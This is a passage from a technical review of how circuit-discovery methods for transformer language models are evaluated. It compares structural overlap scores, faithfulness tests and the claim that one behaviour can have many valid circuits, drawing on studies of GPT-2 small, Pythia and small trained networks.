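On ordinary language models, with published circuits as the reference, ACDC's ROC-AUC was 0.87 on the name task, 0.85 on the task about comparing years, and 0.98 on a small model that fills in the documentation of Python functions. A high ROC-AUC doesn't mean that any particular circuit is close to complete. The main circuit that Conmy and colleagues show for the name task contains nine heads. All nine are in the reference, so precision is 1, but recall is 0.35. They regard this as a success because the nine heads are enough for the task, but on the first view the circuit would be missing 17 heads.

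On the year-comparison task, ACDC returned 68 edges, which cover all five component types in the reference. The team's version of that reference has 262 edges, so recall is about 0.26.

The negative name movers are especially easy to miss. When ACDC was run to find circuits with a high logit difference, it didn't find these heads at any threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference. When it was run to match the model's whole output distribution, it found them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that are not in the reference circuit.

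In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that their method, CD-T, had a higher ROC-AUC than rival methods. They credit this to finding negative and backup name movers that the other methods struggle to find. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit research, also counts backups as part of the circuit. It compares the top heads from six algorithms with the published head classes, including backups, to check that the algorithms find the right components and "not merely a high-scoring subgraph".

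Compiled models look nothing like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and they use only a small part of their activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for the name task.

Gupta and colleagues' training method swaps activations between two inputs, in both the known circuit and the matching part of the transformer, and penalizes the transformer if its output differs from the circuit's. An earlier version of this training used only that penalty, so components outside the circuit could still help compute the output. The newer version also penalizes any change in output when it swaps activations in a component outside the circuit. In the resulting models, these outside swaps almost never changed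 the answer.

This penalty at first had the kind of loophole that Mueller describes. It tested outside components one at a time, so a component could stay inactive until another was disturbed. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues disturbed a random half of the outside components together to discourage what they call backup behaviour.

Tests on models with known circuits are most reliable where redundancy is weakest. InterpBench can show whether a method finds the right parts, but its designers tried to remove the backups that make the first view controversial. Even a built-in circuit doesn't pass every causal test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit in 16 of the models, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They think ablating so many components at once pushes the models into unusual states.

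### Parts that the undamaged model hardly uses

References for ordinary models are open to a more basic objection. Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers only after knocking out the name movers, so their list of heads covers both the undamaged model and the damaged one. A method applied to the undamaged model could find the other 18 heads and still have a recall of only 0.69, because it would miss eight heads that contribute little in normal operation.

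Measurements of single components seem to support the objection. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of one GPT-2 component at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. On average, the answer changed on 2.8% of prompts for components in the reference and 0.9% for components outside it. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which the reference does not classify and whose swap changed the answer almost every time. Some components outside the reference mattered more than some inside it. In the InterpBench model for the same task, swapping any one component of the circuit changed the answer on at least 48% of prompts.

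But redundancy would also produce a low score for a single component, as Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest. The name movers look unimportant by the same measure too, and nobody proposes to drop them. The backups also contribute somewhat before any damage, as the measurements by Gong and colleagues showed.

Other reference circuits have errors unrelated to backups. For the Python task, Conmy and colleagues found that the published circuit, run alone, had an average logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. ACDC's circuit included a head that was missing from the original list. A score based on that list would have counted the head as a mistake, but the researchers who made the list later added it themselves.

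The reply to the objection is strongest for paths that are active all along, because omitting one misdescribes the undamaged model as well as the damaged one. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour also needs to know about dormant paths, but someone who wants to explain an ordinary output may not, so a single list of heads can't serve both purposes. If a reference marked which heads are active from the start and which take over only after damage, researchers could compute recall separately for each group.

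## Second view: a circuit is right if it preserves the model's behaviour

If a reference circuit can contain the wrong heads, it is a poor standard for judging other circuits. On the second view, researchers should judge a circuit by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. If GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" the same margin over the other name, the circuit is right, even if its heads differ from those earlier researchers listed.

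A published circuit is a hypothesis that depends on which prompts the researchers chose, which kinds of component they examined and what threshold they set for including one. For example, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact, so Hanna and colleagues had to ignore MLPs when they compared recovered circuits with Wang's. When a recovered circuit doesn't match the published one, the published one may be wrong. A causal test instead compares the recovered circuit with the model itself.

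Overlap scores also give every edge the same weight. A circuit that lacks one of the reference's 1,000 edges has a recall of 0.999, even if the model can't do the task without that edge.

### High overlap, low faithfulness

The historical statement of this view is the 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues. They test a circuit by intervening on edges. Each component v receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components u, and they replace that sum with

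Σ [i·z + (1 − i)·z′],

where i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z is u's output in the current run, and z′ is its output on a corrupted prompt.

They used six tasks on GPT-2 small, including the name task and the year-comparison task. In the other four, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, name the country a capital belongs to, name the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), or choose a pronoun after a profession, which shows gender bias.

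The experiments compared EAP with a new variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP scores an edge from u to v as (z′ − z)·∇L, where z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so if the loss is flat around the clean prompt, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even when corrupting it completely would do a lot of damage. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, five in these experiments.

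This difference matters for redundant paths. Take the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of two heads. Suppose both outputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and change evenly in between. The gate is flat wherever x + y is above 1, so EAP gives both heads a score of 0. EAP-IG takes gradients at x = y = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so each head's score is 0.4 in magnitude. A method designed to find faithful circuits can therefore detect both paths, although either one would be enough for faithfulness.

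To build a circuit, Hanna and colleagues started at the output and repeatedly added whichever edge leading into the circuit had the largest absolute score. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. In the first version of the paper, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's overall. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the year task and at least 0.2 at every size on the capitals task. On the name task both methods levelled off at 0.6, while circuits based on actual interventions on each edge passed 0.8.

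High overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the reference's components had a faithfulness of 0 on the name task and 0.51 on the year task. For verb agreement, the reference was the circuit based on actual interventions. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit began to overlap with this reference more than EAP-IG's did, but was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

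The zero on the name task is weaker evidence against structural scores than it looks, because it comes from counting components. A circuit can have the right heads with the wrong connections between them. The reference also leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit can match it well and still lack edges that this test requires. The verb result is stronger evidence against structural scores because the overlap in edges was also high.

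Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, after adding two variants of the year task. The IoU of two circuits' components correlated at 0.87 with how faithful one circuit was on the other's task, but overlap predicted little in the middle of the range. The circuits for capitals and categories had an IoU of 0.58, yet the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. IoU is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference. Recall does depend on direction, but using it instead didn't solve the problem.

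Comparing circuits by structure can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family, using a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt and varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, which would normally suggest different mechanisms. But edges found only for one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and the team found no reliable evidence of different computations.

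The same experiments show that a faithfulness test can be too easy. Some researchers test a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components intact, instead of only the edges that the discovery method selected. In these experiments, doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score for a list of edges therefore means little unless the researcher ablates all other edges.

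Hanna and colleagues' examples are mostly of high overlap with low faithfulness, and they don't show that high faithfulness is enough to make a circuit right. Redundant paths can lead to high faithfulness with low overlap, as in the naive circuit for the name task, and Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits. Hanna and colleagues accept that a faithful circuit may be incomplete, especially if it lacks components that push against the right answer. They also suggest a structural score that weights edges by importance, which would fix the problem of counting all edges equally but not the problem of a faulty reference circuit.

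### What MIB rewards

On ordinary language models, MIB uses only causal scores. To evaluate a method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot the faithfulness ratio against size, because the result from a single circuit would depend on the cut-off.

The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), and 0 is best. Only CMD penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the two scores the same way. Both scores reward methods that reach high faithfulness with few edges.

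Mueller and colleagues report the ROC-AUC over edges for the model they trained around a known circuit. The table compares some of their results on the name task.

| Method | ROC-AUC, model with known edges (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Intervening on each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
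| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Intervening on each edge gave the best causal score in the table but a structural score below that of random guessing. Mean ablation gave EAP a slightly better structural score but a much worse causal one. The structural and causal scores come from different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Mueller and colleagues add that they used fewer examples for the exact interventions, which are slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when several are removed together. They also calculated CMD with resample ablation, which favours methods that search in the same way.

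We can see how CMD treats a duplicate path by adding a component E to the example with two active paths. E contributes 3 to the logit difference and A or B contributes the other 3, so the full model has 6. D still does nothing. If we add one component at a time, starting from the empty circuit, three possible rankings score as follows.

| Ranking | Faithfulness with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CMD | ROC-AUC, reference {A, B, E} |
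|---|---|---|---|
| A, E, B, D | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A, B, E, D | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| A, E, D, B | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The ranking that puts the useless D above B gets a better CMD than the one that puts B second, because B adds nothing once A is in the circuit, and including it early delays E. Once A and E are both in, adding B has the same effect on CMD as adding D. CPR gives the same order here, because no circuit outperforms the model. So a method gains nothing on these scores by finding the duplicate path, and it scores worse if it ranks that path too high.

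### Circuits with guarantees

A faithfulness score covers only the prompts and replacement values that the researcher tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays faithful over a whole continuous region. They offer two guarantees:

- Input robustness: for every input within a small distance of some chosen inputs, the outputs of circuit and model differ by at most a tolerance δ. The ablated components have fixed values, such as zero.
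- Patching robustness: on the chosen inputs themselves, the outputs differ by at most δ even if the ablated components take any values they could have on inputs in the region.

To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the full model to a copy that contains only the circuit and feed both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then checks whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. For the second guarantee, they give the model and the copy separate inputs and set the copy's ablated components to the values those components take in the model.

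The tests used four small image networks with 8 to 72 components, and inputs close to three test images at a time. With ordinary sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits were input-robust, depending on the network. All the circuits from the certified search were input-robust, and they were slightly larger. On handwritten digits they averaged 15.8 of the network's 31 neurons, compared with 12.6 for sampling. The certified search took about ten minutes per circuit, while sampling took a third of a second. Under patching, 33% to 63% of the sampled circuits were robust. Current verifiers can't handle large language models, so nobody can yet get such a guarantee for one.

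Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR, and the duplicates cancel, so it outputs x₂.

| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
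|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks faithfulness | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Their basic search is greedy deletion, which, like ACDC, tries removing each component in turn. The result is subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic for a circuit with both guarantees if the patching region includes the input region and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region is also possible there.

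In the original model with A, B and D, we call a circuit faithful if its logit difference is 3. Greedy deletion returns {B} if it tries A before B, and {A} otherwise, so the result depends on the order in which it tries the components, as with ACDC.

Faithfulness is monotonic in this model, since every circuit that contains A or B gives 3. Both results, {A} and {B}, are therefore subset-minimal, and because each has only one component, they are also cardinally minimal. The circuit with both paths, {A, B}, isn't even quasi-minimal, because removing either component leaves a faithful circuit. The choice between {A} and {B} remains arbitrary even with a proof of faithfulness and minimality, because both circuits meet those criteria.

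But a slower search by the same team identifies both paths along the way. It looks for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. In this model, removing A, B or D alone does no harm, and {A, B} is the only pair whose removal does. The search then finds the smallest circuit that contains at least one member of every blocking set it has found, which is again {A} or {B}. Reporting the blocking set along with the circuit would preserve the information about the duplicate path.

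In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that a component's membership in the circuit won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of examples in the dataset. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the data and keep only the components that it selects in nearly all of them. On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges on the name task and 75% fewer on the year task, and their accuracy was still 100%.

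Voting can be worse for duplicate paths than greedy deletion. If the discovery method returned {A} on half of the subsets and {B} on the other half, neither would get enough votes, and the certified circuit would be empty. EAP-IG is less likely to switch between the paths because it can give credit to both, as in the OR gate. The perfect accuracy on GPT-2 small suggests that nothing this severe happened there, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses, because accuracy can stay at 100% while the logit difference falls.

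### What the dropped path adds

Critics object that a researcher who judges circuits by faithfulness and prefers small ones has reason to delete a duplicate path. A defender of the second view can reply that keeping the path would lengthen the explanation without improving its account of any output on the tested inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* acknowledges that its more complete circuits are not significantly more faithful than ordinary ones, which makes it hard to show that they are better. This supports the defender only if faithfulness is the right standard, because the same circuits did better on the necessity test.

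The reply also depends on the inputs tested. If A fails on some ordinary prompts where B works, adding those prompts to the test will bring B back into the circuit. Researchers can check this by running {A} on a wider range of prompts. But if B duplicates A on every input, only an intervention on A will reveal the difference.

Some researchers who prefer small, faithful circuits already require more than faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) trains an AI agent to search for circuits. When circuits are equally faithful, it selects the one that is smaller and needs less compute. It then checks whether the circuit contains the components that earlier researchers found, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. {A} would fail the ablation check, because B would still produce the answer.

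That failure comes from testing the model, so someone who distrusts published references has no reason to dismiss it. The second view is strongest when it claims that test results from the model are better evidence than an earlier list of its parts. This claim doesn't require anyone to leave out B. B is left out only because researchers prefer small circuits and test the circuit alone, never the model without it. {A} is enough for a short account of how the model can produce its usual answers, but it doesn't show that the model needs A.

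## Third view: one behaviour has many valid circuits

A search that returns {A} could just as easily have returned {B}. If {A} is the reference circuit, {B} has a precision and recall of 0, although it reproduces the behaviour just as well. On the third view, the score is at fault because precision and recall assume there is only one right circuit. If a model contains several circuits that work equally well, low overlap with one of them only means that the search found another.

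Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, doubt that there is a single right circuit to find. This goes further than the warning from Hanna and colleagues that a published circuit may be wrong, which leaves room for a better one. Chen and colleagues argue that circuit researchers assume each ability of a model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, and that benchmarks build this assumption in. InterpBench grades circuits against the one its designers trained into the model. MIB rewards small circuits, which makes most sense if compression leads to one essential core.

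### Every circuit in a small network

Nobody can test every subset of edges in a language model, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test exhaustively. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a good explanation.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 had perfect accuracy. For each of these, they interpreted the neurons as logic gates and accepted any assignment of gates that matched the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 accepted assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations in total for one small network.

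They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed, for example, as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". For a given algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the value of a step from one input to another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

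Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. These counts leave out the largest circuits, so the true numbers are higher. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

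The circuit counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 probably differ only in harmless extra components. In the example with components A, B and D, six of the eight subsets are faithful, but only {A} and {B} are minimal. Méloux and colleagues reply that simplicity is a poor way to choose between explanations. They say it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different one because it has one more neuron, and in their experiments sparsity didn't single out one explanation.

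They also question whether uniqueness matters, since physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. The comparison doesn't quite fit circuits, because removing A can test whether the model relies on {A} or on {B}. Only the first claim predicts that the model will fail. The 159 matches are a harder case, because they had already passed a test by intervention.

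### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

To look for the same thing in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues adapted DiscoGP, a discovery method from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). DiscoGP looks for standalone circuits, which do the task while everything outside them contributes zero. Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros to activations from other prompts because those activations can retain traces of the original input, and the removed parts may then still help the circuit. When they ran well-known published circuits with everything else set to zero, performance fell to near-random levels.

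DiscoGP gives each edge e a trainable score lₑ, which decides whether the edge is on or off. Training adjusts the scores to minimize three losses. The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the full model's answers, the completeness loss is low when the rest of the model can only guess, and the sparsity loss is low when few edges are on. Chen and colleagues use the version that selects only edges, and they add a fourth loss for overlap with circuits they have already found:

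(1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R.

E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges already used, and σ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. Reusing an edge in R now adds a penalty, which steers the search towards a new route if one works.

On the name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. That is roughly double the overlap of about 46 edges expected from two random sets of these sizes, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. When they removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each circuit therefore passes a faithfulness test and a necessity test. The team found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with accuracies above 91% and IoUs between 5% and 11%.

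Twenty runs of the search on the name task produced circuits that averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Including every valid path in the reference is sensible when there are only two, giving {A, B}, but less so here, because the union of these 20 circuits already covers more than a fifth of the model.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are present and active while the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which become important once other heads are switched off. Their test can't establish this, because it switches off about 97% of the edges, and a fully dormant path would also pass it, as {B} does when B is dormant.

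The two circuits also do not behave like redundant paths. In the example, B still produces the answer when A is removed. Here, the model fails when the first circuit is removed, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off.

### The edges they all share

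There is good evidence that the 20 circuits share a core. Eleven edges appear in all of them, while in random circuits of this size the chance of even one such edge is practically zero. When Chen and colleagues kept only those 11 edges and zeroed the rest, accuracy was still above 90%. So the 20 circuits have a small working circuit in common, and they look almost unrelated by IoU because it gives each of the 7,382 edges the same weight.

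The team then searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked and found a chain of three, running from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. With only these three edges, the model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

Head 10.7 is an odd one to find in a minimal circuit for answering "Mary", because it is one of the two negative name movers, which push "Mary" down. The wiring suggests an explanation. The chain keeps only the head's value input, which carries the content to be copied. The inputs that determine where the head attends are zero, so it should attend equally to every token so far. It would then push down every name among those tokens, and "John" more than "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. This is an inference from the head's known role, but if it is right, the circuit gets the answer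 by a method that the model doesn't normally use.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong name. Redundancy explains this pattern poorly, because the edges lie on a single path. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head's input should hardly matter, but removing that input too lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%.

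The three edges were also hard to avoid as a set. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the team forbade them during the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The team found good circuits without them only after splitting the task by word order, into prompts where the right name comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and prompts where it comes second. This split makes the task easier, because a circuit can copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name repeats. The experiment shows that no single edge is indispensable, but it doesn't rule out a common core for the task as Wang and colleagues defined it.

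### Stricter tests bring more agreement

Other discovery methods also give varying circuits on the name task. ACDC's result depends on the arbitrary order in which it tries the heads within a layer. EAP's result changes if the prompts use different names. Chen and colleagues also compared repeated runs under different tests. In the table below, the last column is the second column divided by the third.

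| Method and test | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, resample ablation | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the whole output distribution | 226 | 787 | 29% |

The circuits agree far more when the rest of the model carries realistic activations, or when they have to match the model's whole output distribution. Much of the variety therefore depends on how lenient the test is. Chen and colleagues reasonably reply that matching the whole distribution, as in the last row, forces circuits to keep edges unrelated to choosing between two names, and those edges may account for the agreement. Even at 29%, the runs are far from producing a single circuit.

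They also offer a mathematical argument for expecting such variety. Suppose each edge adds a fixed contribution to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some must have nearly the same sum. If the model's top answer always leads by a margin γ, any circuit whose logits stay within γ/2 of the model's will always give the same answer as the model. With enough circuits, at least two of the matching ones must also have little overlap.

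The counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other. The theorem assumes that they also resemble the full model. The guarantee is also weak on realistic data. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP layer, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small and allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If we distinguish just ten levels of logit difference per prompt, 46 prompts allow 10⁴⁶ patterns, which is more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to match. Some may still match, but we would need experiments to find out.

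### Different edges, same computation

Two lists of edges can differ and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges in their circuits for rare and common tokens, and tested whether the mechanisms differed too. In their copying task, the prompt has five random words, a target, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew words from four frequency bands and a natural mixture, took three samples of each, and ran ACDC on five Pythia models for every sample, which gave the 75 circuits.

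Most of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average IoU of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 for circuits from different samples of the same band. Of the edges that ACDC found for only one band, just 1% appeared in all three samples.

To test whether those edges were specialised for the band they came from, the team added them to a core of edges shared by all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

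The size of the common core depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. But edges found in three or more of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. A majority vote can therefore recover a stable circuit that the strict intersection misses.

To check whether these tests can detect a real difference between mechanisms, the team trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines the rule. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and uses a memorized table. Six of the ten learned both rules and, in separate ablations, relied on attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In these six, circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79, while circuits for different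 rules had an IoU of 0.21. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms, at least in small models that researchers trained to have them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that there are many circuits but one mechanism, whereas Chen and colleagues see many mechanisms. (Jingcheng Niu, who co-developed DiscoGP, is an author of both papers.) Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible causes of variation. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may describe the same computation equally well, or the model may have several independent pathways. They have direct evidence for the first two, and say that evidence for the third would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

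Such comparisons also depend on which edges researchers keep when they run a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of the circuit's components. The strict core in Pythia-1.4b had an accuracy of 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, which is the 85-point inflation mentioned earlier. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points.

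Source-level evaluation can also make different circuits look alike, because it restores the edges that distinguish them. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found overlap far more in components than in edges, so a reference that lists only heads and MLP layers would make them look much more similar than the 4.1% suggests.

### Disjoint groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to pretrained language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. The test questions take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" with "Scar", the model must first identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, here "Simba".

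The replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The same replacement in 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that few cases needed the whole group. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases (3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma), two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

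Disjoint subsets existed more often when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic predicts a pattern like this. If the right answer leads by 2 and each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 1, it takes three of them to overturn it, which leaves too few for a second disjoint subset. If each can reduce it by 1.5, any two are enough, so the four neurons form two disjoint pairs.

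The result is a good reason not to call one group of neurons "the" cause of a changed answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model has several routes to the original answer. If two groups were redundant routes to "Scar", the model should still output "Scar" when only one of them is disturbed. Here, disturbing either group alone changed the answer.

### Can use or does use

The most serious objection to the third view is that a search under zero ablation may find a route that the model can use but doesn't. Training a mask means trying a huge number of damaged versions of the model and keeping one that happens to work, and that version may reach the right answer in a way the undamaged model never does. The three-edge chain seems to be an example.

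Another experiment by Yavuz shows how zeroing neurons can mislead. On multiple-choice questions about capitals, zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

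Yu and colleagues would answer that a circuit that needs such constants from outside isn't doing the task alone. That objection is fair if the aim is to find a standalone program, but supplying the constants is better for describing how the model works, because they are always present when it runs.

Other evidence seems to favour a single circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, on six tasks and five models. They took the top 10% of heads and MLP layers as each example's circuit, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, another attribution method. If models switched freely between many circuits, one would expect less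 overlap.

But the repeated components weren't specific to the task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Many of the repeated components are probably general-purpose. Circuits made of single neurons were task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of an example's circuit came from the common set.

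In the same study, circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. With an EAP-IG circuit as the reference, an EAP-IG circuit for the wrong task would therefore usually score higher than a RelP circuit for the right one. Low overlap is weak evidence of an error unless the same method produced both circuits, and high overlap may only reflect components that every task needs.

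Researchers could test whether a model uses several routes by taking two circuits like those for the name task, C1 and C2, and removing parts of them from the full model. The table gives the expected result under each of three explanations.

| Edges removed from the full model | C1 and C2 are redundant routes | Shared edges do the work | C2 works only in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those only in C1 | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
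| Those in C1 or C2 but not both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Those in both | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | Either |

The published figures cover only the removal of a whole circuit, including its shared edges. Resample ablation would be best for this test, so that missing constants don't cause the failures. In the second row, the behaviour could still survive through a third route, so its survival wouldn't prove that the shared edges alone produce it.

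As a second check, researchers could leave the full model intact and compare what C2's components do there with what they do when C2 runs alone on the same prompts. If the heads attend to the same words and write similar outputs in both, C2 is plausibly part of how the model normally works. If a head attends to "Mary" in the full model but equally to every word in the isolated circuit, C2's accuracy in isolation is weak evidence of how the full model finds the name.

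## Is self-repair part of the mechanism or a product of the ablation?

Ablating a few heads can also change what the rest of the model does. Ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers barely reduces its margin for "Mary", so some later components must be writing something different. If those components normally compensate when other heads fail, a reference circuit should list them. If they change only because the ablation puts the model into a state it never reaches otherwise, the reference is correct without them and the necessity test is misleading.

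Researchers have found several sources of self-repair, which need different remedies. After an ablation, some components contribute more to the answer, others suppress it less, and the model's final normalisation step scales up the remaining signal.

### The hydra effect in a larger model

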